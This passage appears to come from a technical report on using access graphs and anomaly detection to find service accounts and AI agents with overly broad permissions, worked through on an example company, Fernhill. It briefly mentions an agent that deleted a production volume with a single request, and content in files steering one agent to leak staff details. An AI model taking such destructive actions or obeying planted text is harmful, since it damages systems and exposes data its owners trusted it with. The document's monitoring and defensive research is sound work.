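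Authority-time is also a sum, so write access to two hundred resources scores a hundred times as much as write access to two. The drawback is that, unlike with a maximum, enough minor permissions outweigh a major one. Under these weights, nine read permissions equal one administrator permission, while in Parisel's control score no amount of read access equals a single write permission. The weights deliberately ignore confidentiality, so read access to the payroll scores the same as read access to the delivery calendar. The scheme handles sensitive data through separate rules.

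Parkinson and colleagues concede that the absolute values of their weights are arbitrary but argue that the order need not be. GitHub and AWS already rank operations by power. The researchers suggest adjusting the weights by replaying records of what agents have done. This would test whether the weights catch attacks early without disrupting ordinary tasks, but it would not show how much damage each kind of access can do.

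How long an agent holds a permission is a poor guide to the damage it can do. An agent that holds an administrator permission for one minute adds as much authority-time as one that holds a read permission for nine minutes, yet the agent at PocketOS deleted a production volume with a single request. Parkinson and colleagues make the same point about disclosure, which can happen in seconds. They would forbid access whose misuse can't be undone, or require approval for each use. A maximum is the better score for that kind of access because it stays high however briefly an agent holds the permission. Authority-time is more useful when the danger grows with exposure, as with a key that somebody might steal.

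## Graph measures that single out broad access

Authority-time and the Azure scores rate an identity by its permissions. An access graph also records who can act as whom, so it supports measures of an identity's position in the network. Researchers developed most of these measures for other networks, such as links between web pages, and some need changes before they make sense for access.

### Degree and weighted degree

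The out-degree of a node is the number of edges that leave it. If *A*(*v*, *u*) is 1 when there is an edge from *v* to *u* and 0 otherwise, then

out-degree(*v*) = Σ *A*(*v*, *u*), summed over every node *u*.

Counting only edges to resources gives the number of resources each Fernhill identity can access directly, from 12 for the backup account to 1 for the scheduling agent and none for the developer. The count takes one pass over the edges, so it is quick even with millions of them.

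Out-degree reveals large direct grants but doesn't count the access an identity gets through other identities. Including edges to other identities raises the scheduling agent's count only to 3, the same as the invoice bot's, even though one of the agent's edges gives it access to all three of the invoice bot's resources.

Weighted degree replaces the 1 counted for each edge with a number that reflects how much access the edge allows. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading and 3 for writing. With these weights, the backup account scores 12, the invoice bot and the build runner 9 each, the reporting agent 4, the scheduling agent 3 and the support agent 2. The invoice bot and the build runner, the two programs that can change records, now score close to the backup account, which can only read them.

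But "may act as" edges have no obvious weight. If such an edge has the same weight as the account it gives access to, the scheduling agent scores 3 + 9 + 9 = 21 and moves from near the bottom of the ranking to the top.

### Reach within *k* steps

Counting the resources within *k* edges of an identity gives a range of measures between direct access (*k* = 1) and full reach. Let *r* be a list with one entry per node, which starts as 1 for the identity and 0 for everything else. Each step computes

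*r*ₜ₊₁ = min(1, *r*ₜ + *A*ᵀ*r*ₜ),

which marks every node one edge further on. The minimum keeps each entry at 1 however many paths lead to the node. At Fernhill, *k* = 2 is enough to find the scheduling agent's full reach, and *k* = 3 the developer's.

A small *k* saves time on a large graph and leaves out long chains that an attacker might not complete. It can also leave out real chains, such as the two long ones in Hu and Khurshid's test.

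*Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (Chen, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) uses almost the same formula to find what share of an organisation's computers an attacker could take over from a given starting point. Its undirected graph connects two computers if any user can access both, on the reasoning that an attacker who controls one can use that user's access to get into the other.

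Under that assumption, a thief who broke into Fernhill's delivery calendar would appear to reach the other eleven resources in one step, because the backup account can read all twelve. This would mislead Fernhill, because the calendar doesn't contain the backup account's key.

Steps can have weights too. *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (2025) gives high weights to connections that let someone control a machine remotely and low weights to database connections, which seldom let an attacker go further. On anonymised snapshots of company networks, removing the high-weight connections reduced the paper's susceptibility scores the most. The weights themselves make this result likely, so it is weak evidence that the weights are right.

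### Betweenness

Betweenness measures how often a node lies on the shortest route between two others. If σ(*s*, *t*) is the number of shortest paths from *s* to *t*, and σ(*s*, *t* | *v*) is the number of those that pass through *v*, then

betweenness(*v*) = Σ σ(*s*, *t* | *v*) / σ(*s*, *t*),

summed over all ordered pairs of connected nodes other than *v*. Fernhill's graph never has two equally short paths between the same nodes, so the formula simply counts pairs.

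The scheduling agent scores 9 because the developer must go through it to reach the delivery calendar, the invoice bot, the build runner and the six resources those two hold. The invoice bot scores 6 because the scheduling agent and the developer both reach three resources through it. The build runner also scores 6, and the other identities score 0.

The backup account's betweenness is 0 because nothing in the graph leads to the account, but a stolen key could still do harm. The score also depends on the graph being complete. Suppose again that an engineer pasted the backup account's key into the build runner's program. That one extra edge raises the backup account's betweenness from 0 to 19, the highest in the company, and triples the build runner's to 18.

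Betweenness requires a search from every node and then a pass back through the results to count paths, so it takes somewhat more computation than finding every node's full reach. An analyst can estimate it on a very large graph from a sample of starting nodes. Betweenness also ignores routes even one step longer than the shortest, although an intruder could use them just as well.

### PageRank

PageRank scores a web page highly if other high-scoring pages link to it. Applied directly to an access graph, it passes rank from identities to the resources they can use, so the backup account, which no edge points to, gets the lowest possible score.

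To rank identities by what they can use, the calculation has to run along the edges backwards:

PR(*v*) = (1 − *d*)/*n* + *d* × Σ PR(*u*)/in(*u*).

The sum covers every node *u* that *v* has an edge to, in(*u*) is the number of nodes with an edge to *u*, and *n* is the number of nodes. The constant *d* is usually 0.85. Nodes with no incoming edges have nowhere to pass their rank, so they spread it evenly over the graph.

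The backup account then has 17.6% of the total rank, the developer 14.3%, the scheduling agent 13.6%, the reporting agent 6.1%, the invoice bot and the build runner 5.7% each, and the support agent 4.6%. The top three are reasonable choices for review. Computing the ranks takes perhaps fifty passes over the edges, far less work than computing betweenness.

However, the formula is flawed for this purpose because an identity's score falls when others gain the same access. It divides each resource's rank among all the identities that can use it. If Fernhill let the reporting agent read the payroll, the backup account's score would drop from 17.6% to 16.4%, even though the account could still read everything.

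PageRank may also add little to a simple count of the edges pointing to each node. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) applied ordinary PageRank to comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found a correlation of 0.798 between the two measures across agents.

### Spread over departments

The participation coefficient measures how evenly an identity's access is divided among groups, here departments. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of its resources in each department, then

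participation = 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ².

The backup account has a quarter of its resources in each of four departments, so it scores 1 − 4 × (1/4)² = 0.75. The reporting agent has one resource in each of the four and also scores 0.75. The scheduling agent reaches three resources in Finance, three in Engineering and one in Customers, so it scores 1 − (9 + 9 + 1)/49 = 0.61. The developer's reach gives the same score. Identities confined to one department score 0, as the scheduling agent would if Fernhill counted only what it holds.

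Entropy answers nearly the same question with the formula

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

The entropy *H* is 2 bits for the backup account and the reporting agent, and 1.45 bits for the scheduling agent. Raising 2 to the power *H* gives the number of departments that would produce the same entropy if access were divided equally among them. That number is 4 for the backup account and the reporting agent, and about 2.7 for the scheduling agent.

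Once the program has computed each identity's reach, both measures take one pass over the results, and both find identities that cross department boundaries, regardless of how many resources they reach. But they measure evenness, so extra access can lower the score. If Fernhill gave the reporting agent the other two Finance resources, its participation would fall from 0.75 to 0.67. An identity with 97 resources in one department and one in each of the other three would score only 0.06. Counting the departments an identity can enter avoids this problem and is worth reporting with either measure.

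Economists use the sum of squared market shares to measure how much a few firms dominate a market. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) applied this measure to the networks that host remote tool servers and got 0.736, where 1 would mean that a single network hosted them all. A company's agents may therefore use many tool servers but depend on very few hosts. The company's access graph will show this dependence only if it includes the hosts as nodes.

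### Unusual neighbourhoods

*OddBall* (2010), a method by Akoglu, McGlohon and Faloutsos, examines each node together with its neighbours and all the edges among them. In many real networks, simple totals for these neighbourhoods follow power laws. For example, the number of edges *y* grows with the number of neighbours *x* roughly as *Cx*^θ, where the program estimates *C* and θ from the whole graph. A node's score is

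max(*y*, *Cx*^θ) / min(*y*, *Cx*^θ) × ln(|*y* − *Cx*^θ| + 1).

The fraction measures how many times larger or smaller the total is than predicted, and the logarithm gives more weight to a larger absolute gap. A neighbourhood with 300 edges scores 56 if the rule predicts 30, while one with 30 edges scores 33 if the rule predicts 3.

This rule flags nothing at Fernhill. The backup account has 12 neighbours and 12 edges, the reporting agent has 4 of each, and the developer has 1 of each. Every identity is exactly on the line because Fernhill's resources have no edges to one another. The rule would flag an identity that has direct access to a resource and can also reach it through another account, which is untidy but not especially dangerous.

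One of OddBall's other rules uses the total weight of a neighbourhood's edges and suits access graphs better. It could find an identity whose few edges are unusually powerful. Estimating the line requires far more than seven identities. OddBall can also handle large graphs, as its experiments included networks with up to 1.6 million nodes.

Many newer detectors use neural networks that learn what a node's surroundings normally look like. In *A Survey of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Cybersecurity Anomaly Detection*, Jiang, Ryan and colleagues (2025) find that it is hard to tell why most of these detectors flag what they do, and that most take a lot of computation to run. Studies are also hard to compare because their data and metrics differ so much.

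Learned detectors can also go out of date quickly. Zhou, Lal and colleagues (2024) report in *KnowGraph* that fraud detection on eBay transactions lost over half its accuracy when one new day of data entered the graph. They also report that combining neural networks with as few as three rules from human experts gave better results than purely learned detectors.

Zhou and colleagues also used 1.6 billion login events from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Like the eBay data, these events record what accounts did. A graph of logins can reveal an intruder. In *Breaking The Attack Graph*, Simakov removes each day's expected logins and looks for stars, which suggest reconnaissance, and chains, which suggest someone moving from machine to machine. But a login graph has no edge for a key that nobody has used, so it can't replace an access graph for finding broad access.

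### Size, spread and position

| Identity | Resources held | Resources reached | Participation (reach) | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup account | 12 | 12 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Reporting agent | 4 | 4 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Invoice bot | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Build runner | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Support agent | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Scheduling agent | 1 | 7 | 0.61 | 9 |
| Developer | 0 | 7 | 0.61 | 0 |

Three separate measures describe an identity's access: how much it can reach, how many parts of the company that covers, and whether other identities depend on it as a route. The backup account can reach the most, but no other identity goes through it. The reporting agent can reach a third as much, across just as many parts of the company. The scheduling agent has almost no access of its own, but other identities depend on it as a route more than on any other.

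Ranking by any one column would miss an identity that deserves attention. Averaging the columns would not fix this, because it tends to rank identities that are fairly high on every measure above those that are extreme on one. Reviewing the top few identities on each measure is safer.

### Heat-ray: cutting many paths at once

*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) tested a measure of position on a real organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. It studied "identity snowball attacks", in which an attacker takes over one computer, uses the accounts of people logged in there to take over others, and repeats the process from each new computer.

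The graph covered eight and a half days in March 2007. It had 351,919 nodes (machines, accounts and security groups) and 4,516,176 edges, most of which recorded group membership. From 981 of 1,000 randomly chosen machines, an attacker could eventually take over more than 1,000 others. Even if stolen credentials worked only at the moment someone logged in, the median attack reached over 700 machines within a day, based on a sample of 100 machines.

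Heat-ray, the researchers' program, searches for a few edges whose removal separates many pairs of machines, a problem known as sparsest cut. In effect, it tries to minimise

cost of the removed edges / number of pairs they separate.

An exact answer is impractical on a graph of this size, so the program samples up to 1,000 starting nodes, finds shortest paths around each, and counts how many paths cross each edge. This count is betweenness for edges instead of nodes. Sampling kept each calculation to about a minute. Dunagan and colleagues estimate that finding the shortest paths without sampling would have taken more than 10,000 times as long.

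The busiest edge is often one that people need, so the disruption from removing it matters. At Fernhill, the edge from the developer to the scheduling agent is on ten shortest paths, and the agent's two keys are on eight each. Removing the busiest edge would stop the developer from using the agent. Heat-ray learns which changes are acceptable from the ones an administrator accepts or rejects, then proposes new ones.

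The first round of changes reduced the number of dangerous starting machines from 981 to 453. After ten rounds, 41 remained, a fall of 96%. Heat-ray had made 9,000 proposals, of which 1,745 were acceptable, and the process took less than three hours.

The researchers also tried simpler rules based on degree. One ranked security groups by their number of members times the number of machines they administered. Another ranked accounts by the number of machines they logged in to times the number they administered.

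| Method | Machines, of 1,000, that could still reach over 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| No changes | 981 |
| Restrict logins by the top-ranked accounts | over 776 |
| Remove the top-ranked groups' administrative rights | over 503 |
| Both rules together | over 240 |
| Heat-ray, ten rounds | 41 |

Choosing groups by membership alone was almost useless, since only 2.4% of the 3,000 largest groups had administrative rights on any machine.

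This is good evidence that analysing paths picks up something that counting direct access misses. The size of the advantage is less certain, because Heat-ray recalculated after every round while the rules appear to have ranked everything once, and the combined rule had 6,000 proposals while Heat-ray had 9,000. The study also covers only one organisation, and the researchers used general guidelines to judge whether changes were acceptable, so they may have approved some that would have disrupted people's work.

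### Impact scores and paths to critical systems

Purvine, Johnson and Lo (2016), in *A Graph-Based Impact Metric for Mitigating Lateral Movement Cyber Attacks*, propose impact scores for each machine and for the whole network, based on an attacker's possible paths as those paths change over time. Their example on a public data set shows how to calculate the scores but doesn't test whether they predict damage.

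An earlier metric by Johnson (2013) works in the opposite direction, giving each node the likelihood that an attacker could reach it from an arbitrary other node. At Fernhill, five of the seven identities can reach the invoices, and one can reach payroll.

A simple network-wide measure is the number of identity-resource pairs in which the identity can reach the resource. Fernhill has 38, and recording the pasted backup key in the graph would raise the total to 57. A company that recalculated this total every night would notice the jump even if it had never thought to watch the build runner.

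BloodHound, a tool from the security company SpecterOps, began as a way of mapping paths through Windows directories, the systems in which many organisations keep their accounts and groups. One of its measures is

exposure = identities with a path to a critical system / all identities.

If Fernhill treats only the payroll as critical, its exposure is one in seven (14%). If it chooses supplier payments instead, its exposure is four in seven (57%), because the invoice bot, the backup account, the scheduling agent and the developer can all reach them. Two companies can compare their exposure only if they chose their critical systems in the same way.

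Figures from different graphs are also hard to compare because they count different things. Heat-ray's starting figure, 981 in 1,000, is the share of machines that can reach a large number of others. Sitharaman and colleagues found that 12 of 250 users (5%) in a simulated company had escalation paths to production resources.

SpecterOps (2025) reports that organisations using attack paths to protect identities almost always focus on the most privileged ones. Dunagan and colleagues reject that approach for large organisations because they consider losing many ordinary desktops unacceptable too. The two aims need different measures. Exposure shows how many identities threaten a chosen system, while Heat-ray's count finds the edges that let an intrusion spread anywhere.

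SpecterOps has since extended BloodHound beyond Windows directories. A white paper from SpecterOps (2025) describes an intrusion in which a group known as Storm-0501 gained control of a Windows domain, then entered Microsoft Entra ID, a cloud identity system. The group exploited weaknesses in multi-factor login policies and in synchronisation accounts, which are service identities that copy account data between the two systems. A graph of either system alone would not have shown the path between them.

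The white paper also argues that two competing kinds of access-management product could not have prevented the intruders' movement. SpecterOps has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

### What transfers to AI agents

No published study appears to have tested whether any of these measures picks out AI agents with dangerous access. Some recent work comes close. *SoK* (2025), which reviews trust and authorisation in agents, lists the set of resources a subject can reach in a permission graph as one way to measure an action's impact. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026) tests how well AI agents investigate questions such as which identities in a company's live AWS accounts would give an attacker the widest reach, but it does not examine the agents' own access.

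Measures of size and spread should transfer from service accounts to agents with little change, because a key opens the same resources whether a backup script or a language model holds it. The Heat-ray results also give some reason to expect that an agent's position in the graph matters, since an agent with keys to other accounts connects identities just as an administrator who logs in to many machines does.

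An agent's position in the graph depends on who can give it tasks as well as on keys, because those people can borrow its access. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes this risk for an agent that developers share across an organisation. If all 40 of Fernhill's employees could give tasks to the scheduling agent, and none had another route to what it can reach, its betweenness would rise from 9 to 360 without any change to its permissions. The figure should rise, but 360 is accurate only if the agent complies with every request.

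Agents can also influence one another through what they read. Surapani and colleagues argue that a system needs two graphs to decide whether an action is legitimate. One traces authority from the user to the agent and the services it calls. The other traces content from its source document or message to wherever it might go. An access graph covers much of the authority graph but little of the content graph.

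Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way of including some of this influence. An edge from agent *U* to agent *V* requires that *U* can write to something *V* reads, or that the two can communicate directly. Parisel treats direct communication as two-way, because the agent that receives a task can influence the sender through its reply. The edge also has to pass a test of how much of the organisation the pair covers:

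max *d*(*a*, *b*) ≥ θ.

When the agents share a resource, *a* is anything *U* can write to and *b* is anything *V* can read. When they communicate directly, *a* and *b* can be anything either agent can use. The distance *d* works like Parisel's data score for a pair of permissions, but replaces impact with a multiplier between 1 and 2 for sensitive resources. The organisation chooses the threshold θ.

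At Fernhill, the invoice bot can change invoices, the build runner can change code, and the reporting agent reads both. If we use the tree from the Azure example and ignore sensitivity, each pair covers resources that meet only at the root, so *d* is 0.5 and both edges pass a threshold of 0.5. Adding these edges to the access graph doubles the number of resources the invoice bot can reach or influence, from three to six. The scheduling agent's total rises from seven to nine, and the reporting agent's betweenness rises from 0 to 10.

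These figures overstate what is likely to happen. Text in an invoice might cause the reporting agent to put staff details in a report, but that wouldn't show the details to the invoice bot. Parisel describes the model as a conservative screen for risky configurations, not evidence that one agent can command another.

The paper claims that *d* is an ultrametric, as Parisel did for the data score, but this is also untrue if sensitivity varies within a department. Suppose Fernhill's payroll has the highest multiplier, 2, and the staff directory and orders have the lowest, 1. The distance from payroll to orders is then 1, while the distance from payroll to the directory is 0.0625 and from the directory to orders is 0.5. The direct distance is longer than the other two combined, so *d* fails even the ordinary triangle inequality. The influence graph does not need that property, because its definition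 uses the largest distance over all pairs.

Parisel's method has so far been shown only on an illustrative example, so it is unknown how many harmless pairs it would flag in a real company. Its account of gatekeeping is still useful for drawing an access graph. An agent that approves other identities' access requests may have no data permissions itself, in which case it would score 0 on every measure in Fernhill's table unless the graph had an edge for approval.

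Agents may also change too quickly for a graph that is recalculated nightly. Heat-ray treated every login in its eight and a half days of data as one that could happen again, which suits people who use the same machines each week. A sub-agent that exists for ten minutes could start and finish between two calculations. Recording its access under the parent agent, as in the inventory, would keep that access in the graph but make the parent's access look broader than it is at any one moment.

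## Deciding which identities are unusual

The graph measures rank Fernhill's identities but don't determine which ones need review. To turn a score into an alert, a company has to choose a peer group, a baseline and a threshold. A peer group is a set of identities with the same kind of job. The baseline is the normal amount of access or activity for the group, or for a single identity based on its own history. The threshold is how far from the baseline an identity has to be before someone should review it.

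### An outlier score for six identities

The simplest choice is to treat all six of Fernhill's non-human identities as one peer group and compare how many resources each can reach: 2, 3, 3, 4, 7 and 12. The baseline is the median, 3.5. The distances from it are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 8.5, and the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 1. Each identity's score is

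0.6745 × (reach − median) / MAD.

If the values follow a bell curve, the constant makes the score roughly comparable to a number of standard deviations. The backup account scores 5.7 and the scheduling agent 2.4. With a common threshold of 3.5, Fernhill would get one alert, for the backup account.

The more familiar method, which uses the mean and standard deviation, would do worse. The backup account raises the mean to 5.2 and the standard deviation to 3.8, which lowers its own score to 1.8. In a group of six, no identity can score above 2.04 by that method, however broad its access, so a threshold of 3 would never produce an alert.

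The median avoids that problem, but the check still flags the backup account and misses the scheduling agent. The backup account has to read everything to copy it. The scheduling agent has to book deliveries and start two jobs, and neither task requires the keys to two other accounts. Lowering the threshold to 2 would flag the agent, but it would still rank as less unusual than the backup account, which needs the access it has.

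### Job, use and position

A narrower peer group can correct both verdicts. In a larger company with nine backup accounts that each reach 11 to 13 resources, an account that reaches 12 would score close to 0. Suppose the company also has seven scheduling agents, four that reach one resource and three that reach two. If Fernhill's agent joined them, the median would be 1.5, the MAD 0.5 and the agent's score 7.4.

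There is evidence for grouping identities by job. Kent and Liebrock, in *Differentiating User Authentication Graphs*, found that the login graphs of system administrators differ in size and complexity from those of ordinary users. A single baseline for the whole company would therefore tend to flag administrators even when their activity is normal for their job.

Service identities are often copies with the same permissions. If more than half of a peer group reach the same number of resources, the MAD is 0 and the formula fails. Flagging any member that differs from the rest works better in that case. Comparing peers also can't find excess access that the peers share. If most of the seven scheduling agents had also picked up spare keys, a reach of seven would look normal. Grouping identities by their permissions instead of their jobs has a similar flaw, because it puts an identity with too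 much access among others that have the same excess.

Fernhill has one backup account and one scheduling agent, so it has no peers to compare them with and needs other evidence:

| | Backup account | Scheduling agent |
|---|---|---|
| Resources reached | 12 | 7 |
| Outlier score | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| Resources its job needs | 12 | 1 |
| Resources used in 90 days | 12 | 4 |
| Betweenness | 0 | 9 |
| Reach divided by resources held | 1 | 7 |

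Comparing an identity's access with its job shows most clearly whether the identity is unusual, but only if someone has recorded the job, as in the inventory's purpose field. Comparing access with use is less complete. It reveals the idle key to the invoice bot's account but makes the build runner's key look justified, because the agent uses that key every night even though it only needs to start a build.

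The scheduling agent has the highest betweenness of the six identities, but the outlier formula gives it only 1.35 because two of the others have a betweenness of 6 and three have 0. A better measure is an identity's reach divided by the number of resources it holds directly. This ratio is 7 for the scheduling agent and 1 for each of the others, so no threshold is needed. However, the ratio detects borrowed access, and it would miss an identity that holds all of its excess access directly.

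### Counting false alarms

Six identities are few enough to check by hand. Suppose instead that a company has 10,000 identities, and 20 of them have access that is far too broad. A test that finds 90% of the 20 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would give 18 correct alerts and about 200 false ones (0.02 × 9,980), so about 8% of the alerts would be correct. If each alert takes 15 minutes to check, checking them all would take about 55 hours.

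If *p* is the share of identities that are too broad, *t* the share of those that the test finds, and *f* the share of the others that it wrongly flags, then the share of correct alerts is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, *f* matters much more than *t*. Finding all 20 identities instead of 90% of them would add two correct alerts. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would remove about 180 false alerts and make nearly half of the remaining alerts correct.

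The value of *p* depends on what the company is looking for. If it were looking for any identity with unused access, and 2,000 of the 10,000 had some, the same test would produce 1,800 correct alerts and 160 false ones. Outlier tests are therefore much more reliable for finding common problems, such as unused access, than rare dangers.

The number of false alarms also depends on how often the test runs. A reviewer who decides that the backup account needs its access can record the decision and not see the alert again, but a test of behaviour runs on new events every day and can raise new false alarms each time. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which presents a detector for unapproved agents on company computers, adds that the harm from a false alarm depends on who receives it. A false alarm takes an analyst a few minutes, but users interrupted at every software build would stop trusting the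 detector within a day.

A company can decide how many identities to flag as unusual based on how many alerts its staff have time to review. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared detectors by the share of attacks they found when limited to ten false alarms a day. The tests used a simulated company with 200 people, 23 software services and about 415,000 log events a day.

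| Method | Attacks found | False alarms a day | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-bad patterns | 73% | 4,640 | 1% or less |
| Behaviour baselines | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Rules with exceptions for each identity | 60% | 62 | 52% |
| Combined signals, weighted by rarity | 62% | 30 | 49% |
| Tuned rules and baselines, combined over a graph | 71% | 19 | 71% |

Behaviour baselines appear to perform well until the limit applies. Weighting by rarity makes the largest difference. The program divides the strength of each signal by 1 + *n*/10 to get its weight, where *n* is how many times a day its rule fires. A signal of strength 0.8 has a weight of 0.73 if its rule fires once a day and 0.03 if it fires 300 times. The program then combines an identity's weights as if they were independent probabilities, so two weights of 0.5 make a risk of 0.75. Compared with a milder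 reduction for frequent rules, this cut false alarms from 290 a day to 30 without missing any more attacks.

Canale's simulation logs everything and links every record to the right identity, so these results are best cases. When Canale removed the table that links devices to their owners, evidence about one person was split between two identities and false alarms rose by 64%. The share of attacks that the best method found fell from 97% to 30% on ten types of attack added after the tuning. When the fleet was ten times as large, the share that one of the combined methods could find within the limit halved. Attacks make up a smaller share of events as a company grows, so the same detector can perform worse.

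### Access that rises and falls

An identity's own history can serve as its baseline. Parisel's 2026 study followed about 31,000 non-human identities in one Azure tenant for about a year, using roughly 100 snapshots of their permissions.

The method treats each distinct set of roles, together with the level of the Azure tree at which each role applies, as a profile. It draws an arrow from one profile to another whenever an identity makes that change between snapshots. Profiles form a cycle if the arrows lead from each of them to all the others. Parisel calls the cycle an oscillator if every arrow in it has a direct reverse, and a ratchet if at least one does not. In a ratchet, for example, an identity might go straight from Reader to Owner but return only through Contributor.

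Parisel grouped the identities by tracing which profiles had merged over the year. In the largest group, with about 1,200 identities, 132 had ratchets that recurred across several lengths of observation window, not counting eight borderline cases. Parisel then tested whether a single short window could predict which ratchets would recur. About 98% of the predictions were correct (a precision of 0.979), and they identified about 77% of the ratchets that did recur (the recall). The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.860.

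These figures pool three settings, with windows of 15, 18 and 21 snapshots, so they count some identities up to three times. All six wrong predictions came from the 15-snapshot window, and the paper's claim of "zero false positives" is true only for the other two.

The high precision also results partly from how the test is set up. Every window ends on the same date, so each longer window contains the shorter ones. A ratchet in the last 15 snapshots will usually appear in the last 20 and the last 50 as well, unless the added earlier snapshots contain a reverse step. Parisel acknowledges that the predictions and the answers used to check them come from the same period, which makes the figures upper bounds.

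A more basic problem is that the target is persistence of the pattern rather than misuse. Parisel's definition of a ratchet requires only a step without a direct reverse, which could lower the level of access or leave it the same, even though the paper describes ratchets as irreversible escalation. In a second group, five identities had the same ratchet, which the paper encodes as 1/30. The paper's key defines that code as a cycle in which no step changes the privilege score, so these ratchets involved no escalation by that measure.

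Parisel also states that nobody has tested whether ratchets correspond to real security incidents, and the evidence comes from one tenant and one author. For ranking identities, Parisel's rule of rating each one by the most powerful state in its cycle seems more useful than rating it by the cycle's shape.

### Baselines from login records

*Authentication graphs* (Kent, Liebrock and Neil, 2015) represented a network's login records as a separate graph for each user. An account that starts logging in to an unusual set of machines may have been stolen. Kent and colleagues built a classifier on this idea. According to *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021), it detected 28% of compromised accounts and wrongly flagged one user in 800. In the company with 10,000 identities and 20 bad ones, those rates would give about six correct alerts and 12 false ones. That ratio is much better than in the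 earlier example, but the classifier would miss 14 of the 20 bad identities.

False alarms are hard to avoid because ordinary behaviour changes so much. *Detecting malicious logins as graph anomalies* (2019) shows that one user's login graphs varied considerably in size and shape over seven consecutive days. A first-time connection is also weak evidence of an attack, because users often connect to new machines. *Graph link prediction in computer networks using Poisson matrix factorisation* (2020) reports that, in 90 days of logins at Los Alamos National Laboratory, many new links between users and computers formed every day in normal operation.

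Hopper, a system built by Ho and colleagues, looks for intruders who switch credentials as they move between machines. An intruder who takes over Alice's laptop usually wants a machine that Alice can't use, so they have to steal someone else's credentials on the way. Hopper links logins that could form a chain, where each starts on the machine where the previous one ended, less than 24 hours earlier. It raises an alert if the chain switches to another person's credentials and reaches a machine that Alice hasn't used in the past month. The records often don't show whether Alice or another user made the last login from a machine they share. In those cases, Hopper scores how rare each chain is and reports only the most suspicious ones, up to a daily limit.

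The researchers tested Hopper on 15 months of logins at the storage company Dropbox, 784 million in all. It detected 309 of 327 attacks (94.5%). All but one of the attacks were simulated. The other, which Hopper detected, was an exercise by Dropbox's own team of professional attackers. Half of the 18 misses happened because Dropbox's records listed the wrong owner or type for a machine, so Hopper would have caught them with a better inventory.

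Hopper raised 3,560 false alarms in 396 days, about nine a day. The best earlier system raised 27,927 while finding the same number of attacks. Hopper's false alarms were only 0.12% of the logins it examined, but Dropbox knew of no real attack of this kind in the period, so every alert outside the exercise was false.

The result provides little evidence about service identities, because Hopper filters out most of what they do. About 30 automated connections accounted for over 16 million of the 19.5 million logins that remained after an initial clean-up, and Hopper removed them once the security team had approved the list. It also ignores about 42,000 logins in which people used service accounts as intended, and single-step logins by users or from machines less than a week old. These filters sensibly reduce false alarms about people, but Hopper would miss an attacker who took over an approved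 automated connection. At Fernhill, the scheduling agent switches to the build runner's credentials every night as part of its job, so a change of credentials would not be a sign of trouble.

### Learned detectors on cloud logs

Cloud logs record the actions of service identities as well as people, and several researchers have trained graph neural networks on these logs. *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks* (Nandan, Brautbar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained and tested on 60 days of AWS logs from five organisations. Most of the researchers work only for the security company CrowdStrike. Their model keeps a numerical summary of the past behaviour of each account and resource. For every new event, it estimates how likely that account was to act on that resource in that way, and flags unlikely events. The researchers trained the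 model on the first 95% of each log and tested it on the rest, roughly the last three days.

For most of the organisations, the model raised about one alert an hour after the researchers grouped related events. A security expert judged 942 of the 1,066 alerts (88%) harmless. Hand-written rules raised 3,358 alerts, of which 98% were harmless. The model found ten events of at least medium risk, and the rules found one. The four most serious events were all in one organisation, where people seemed to be using unusual tools to connect to cloud storage and delete things.

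Nobody reviewed the events that neither method flagged, so the number of attacks the model missed is unknown. The model did miss the medium-risk event that the rules found, in which someone deleted a storage folder by hand. The account had often used that folder, so the model treated the deletion as normal. New resources caused bursts of false alarms, so the researchers added another model, which ignores resources, to suppress them.

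*Graph Neural Network–Based Adaptive Threat Detection for Cloud Identity and Access Management* (Madireddy, 2025) reports much better figures, with a precision of 0.93, a recall of 0.91 and a false-positive rate of 0.04. The abstract mentions real data, but the description of the experiment mentions only synthetic logs for 500 users, 60 roles and 300 resources over 30 days. The three figures are consistent only if about 37% of the test cases were attacks. If attacks made up 0.2% of cases, as in the example of 20 in 10,000, the same detector would have a precision of about 4%.

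*A Consensus-Bayesian Framework for Detecting Malicious Activity in Enterprise Directory Access Graphs* (Uppuluri, Noushad and Kumar, 2026) presents a detector that looks for users whose file access diverges from that of their usual group. This detector, too, was tested only on synthetic graphs, with anomalies that the researchers inserted.

A learned model should at least beat a simple count, but the graph neural network that Canale tested did not. The test measured how often each method ranked a random attack event above a random harmless one. In the simulated company, the neural network did so 64–70% of the time, while a count of each node's connections did so 90–94% of the time. On real login records from Los Alamos, the figures were 56% for the neural network and 66% for the count. First-time connections in those records set off 32,000 signals a day, and Canale's full set of methods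 detected the red team, the people playing the attackers, only once within the alert limit.

### Why agents make baselines unstable

None of these detection rates comes from a test on AI agents, and unusual behaviour is probably harder to detect in agents. A behavioural baseline relies on next month's work resembling last month's, but an agent's work depends on what people ask of it. If Fernhill's support agent handled 200 requests a day and one in 20 required a combination of tools and records it had not used before, a detector that flags new behaviour would raise ten false alarms a day about that one agent.

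Model updates change many agents at once. If Fernhill moved all its agents to a new model overnight, they might call different tools, read more files or split jobs into more steps the next morning, even though their permissions and tasks had not changed. Every agent would look unusual compared with its own past. Comparing agents with their peers works better, because the peers change together. Recording the model version would also let Fernhill start a new baseline on the day of the change, although the detector would have little history to compare against at first.

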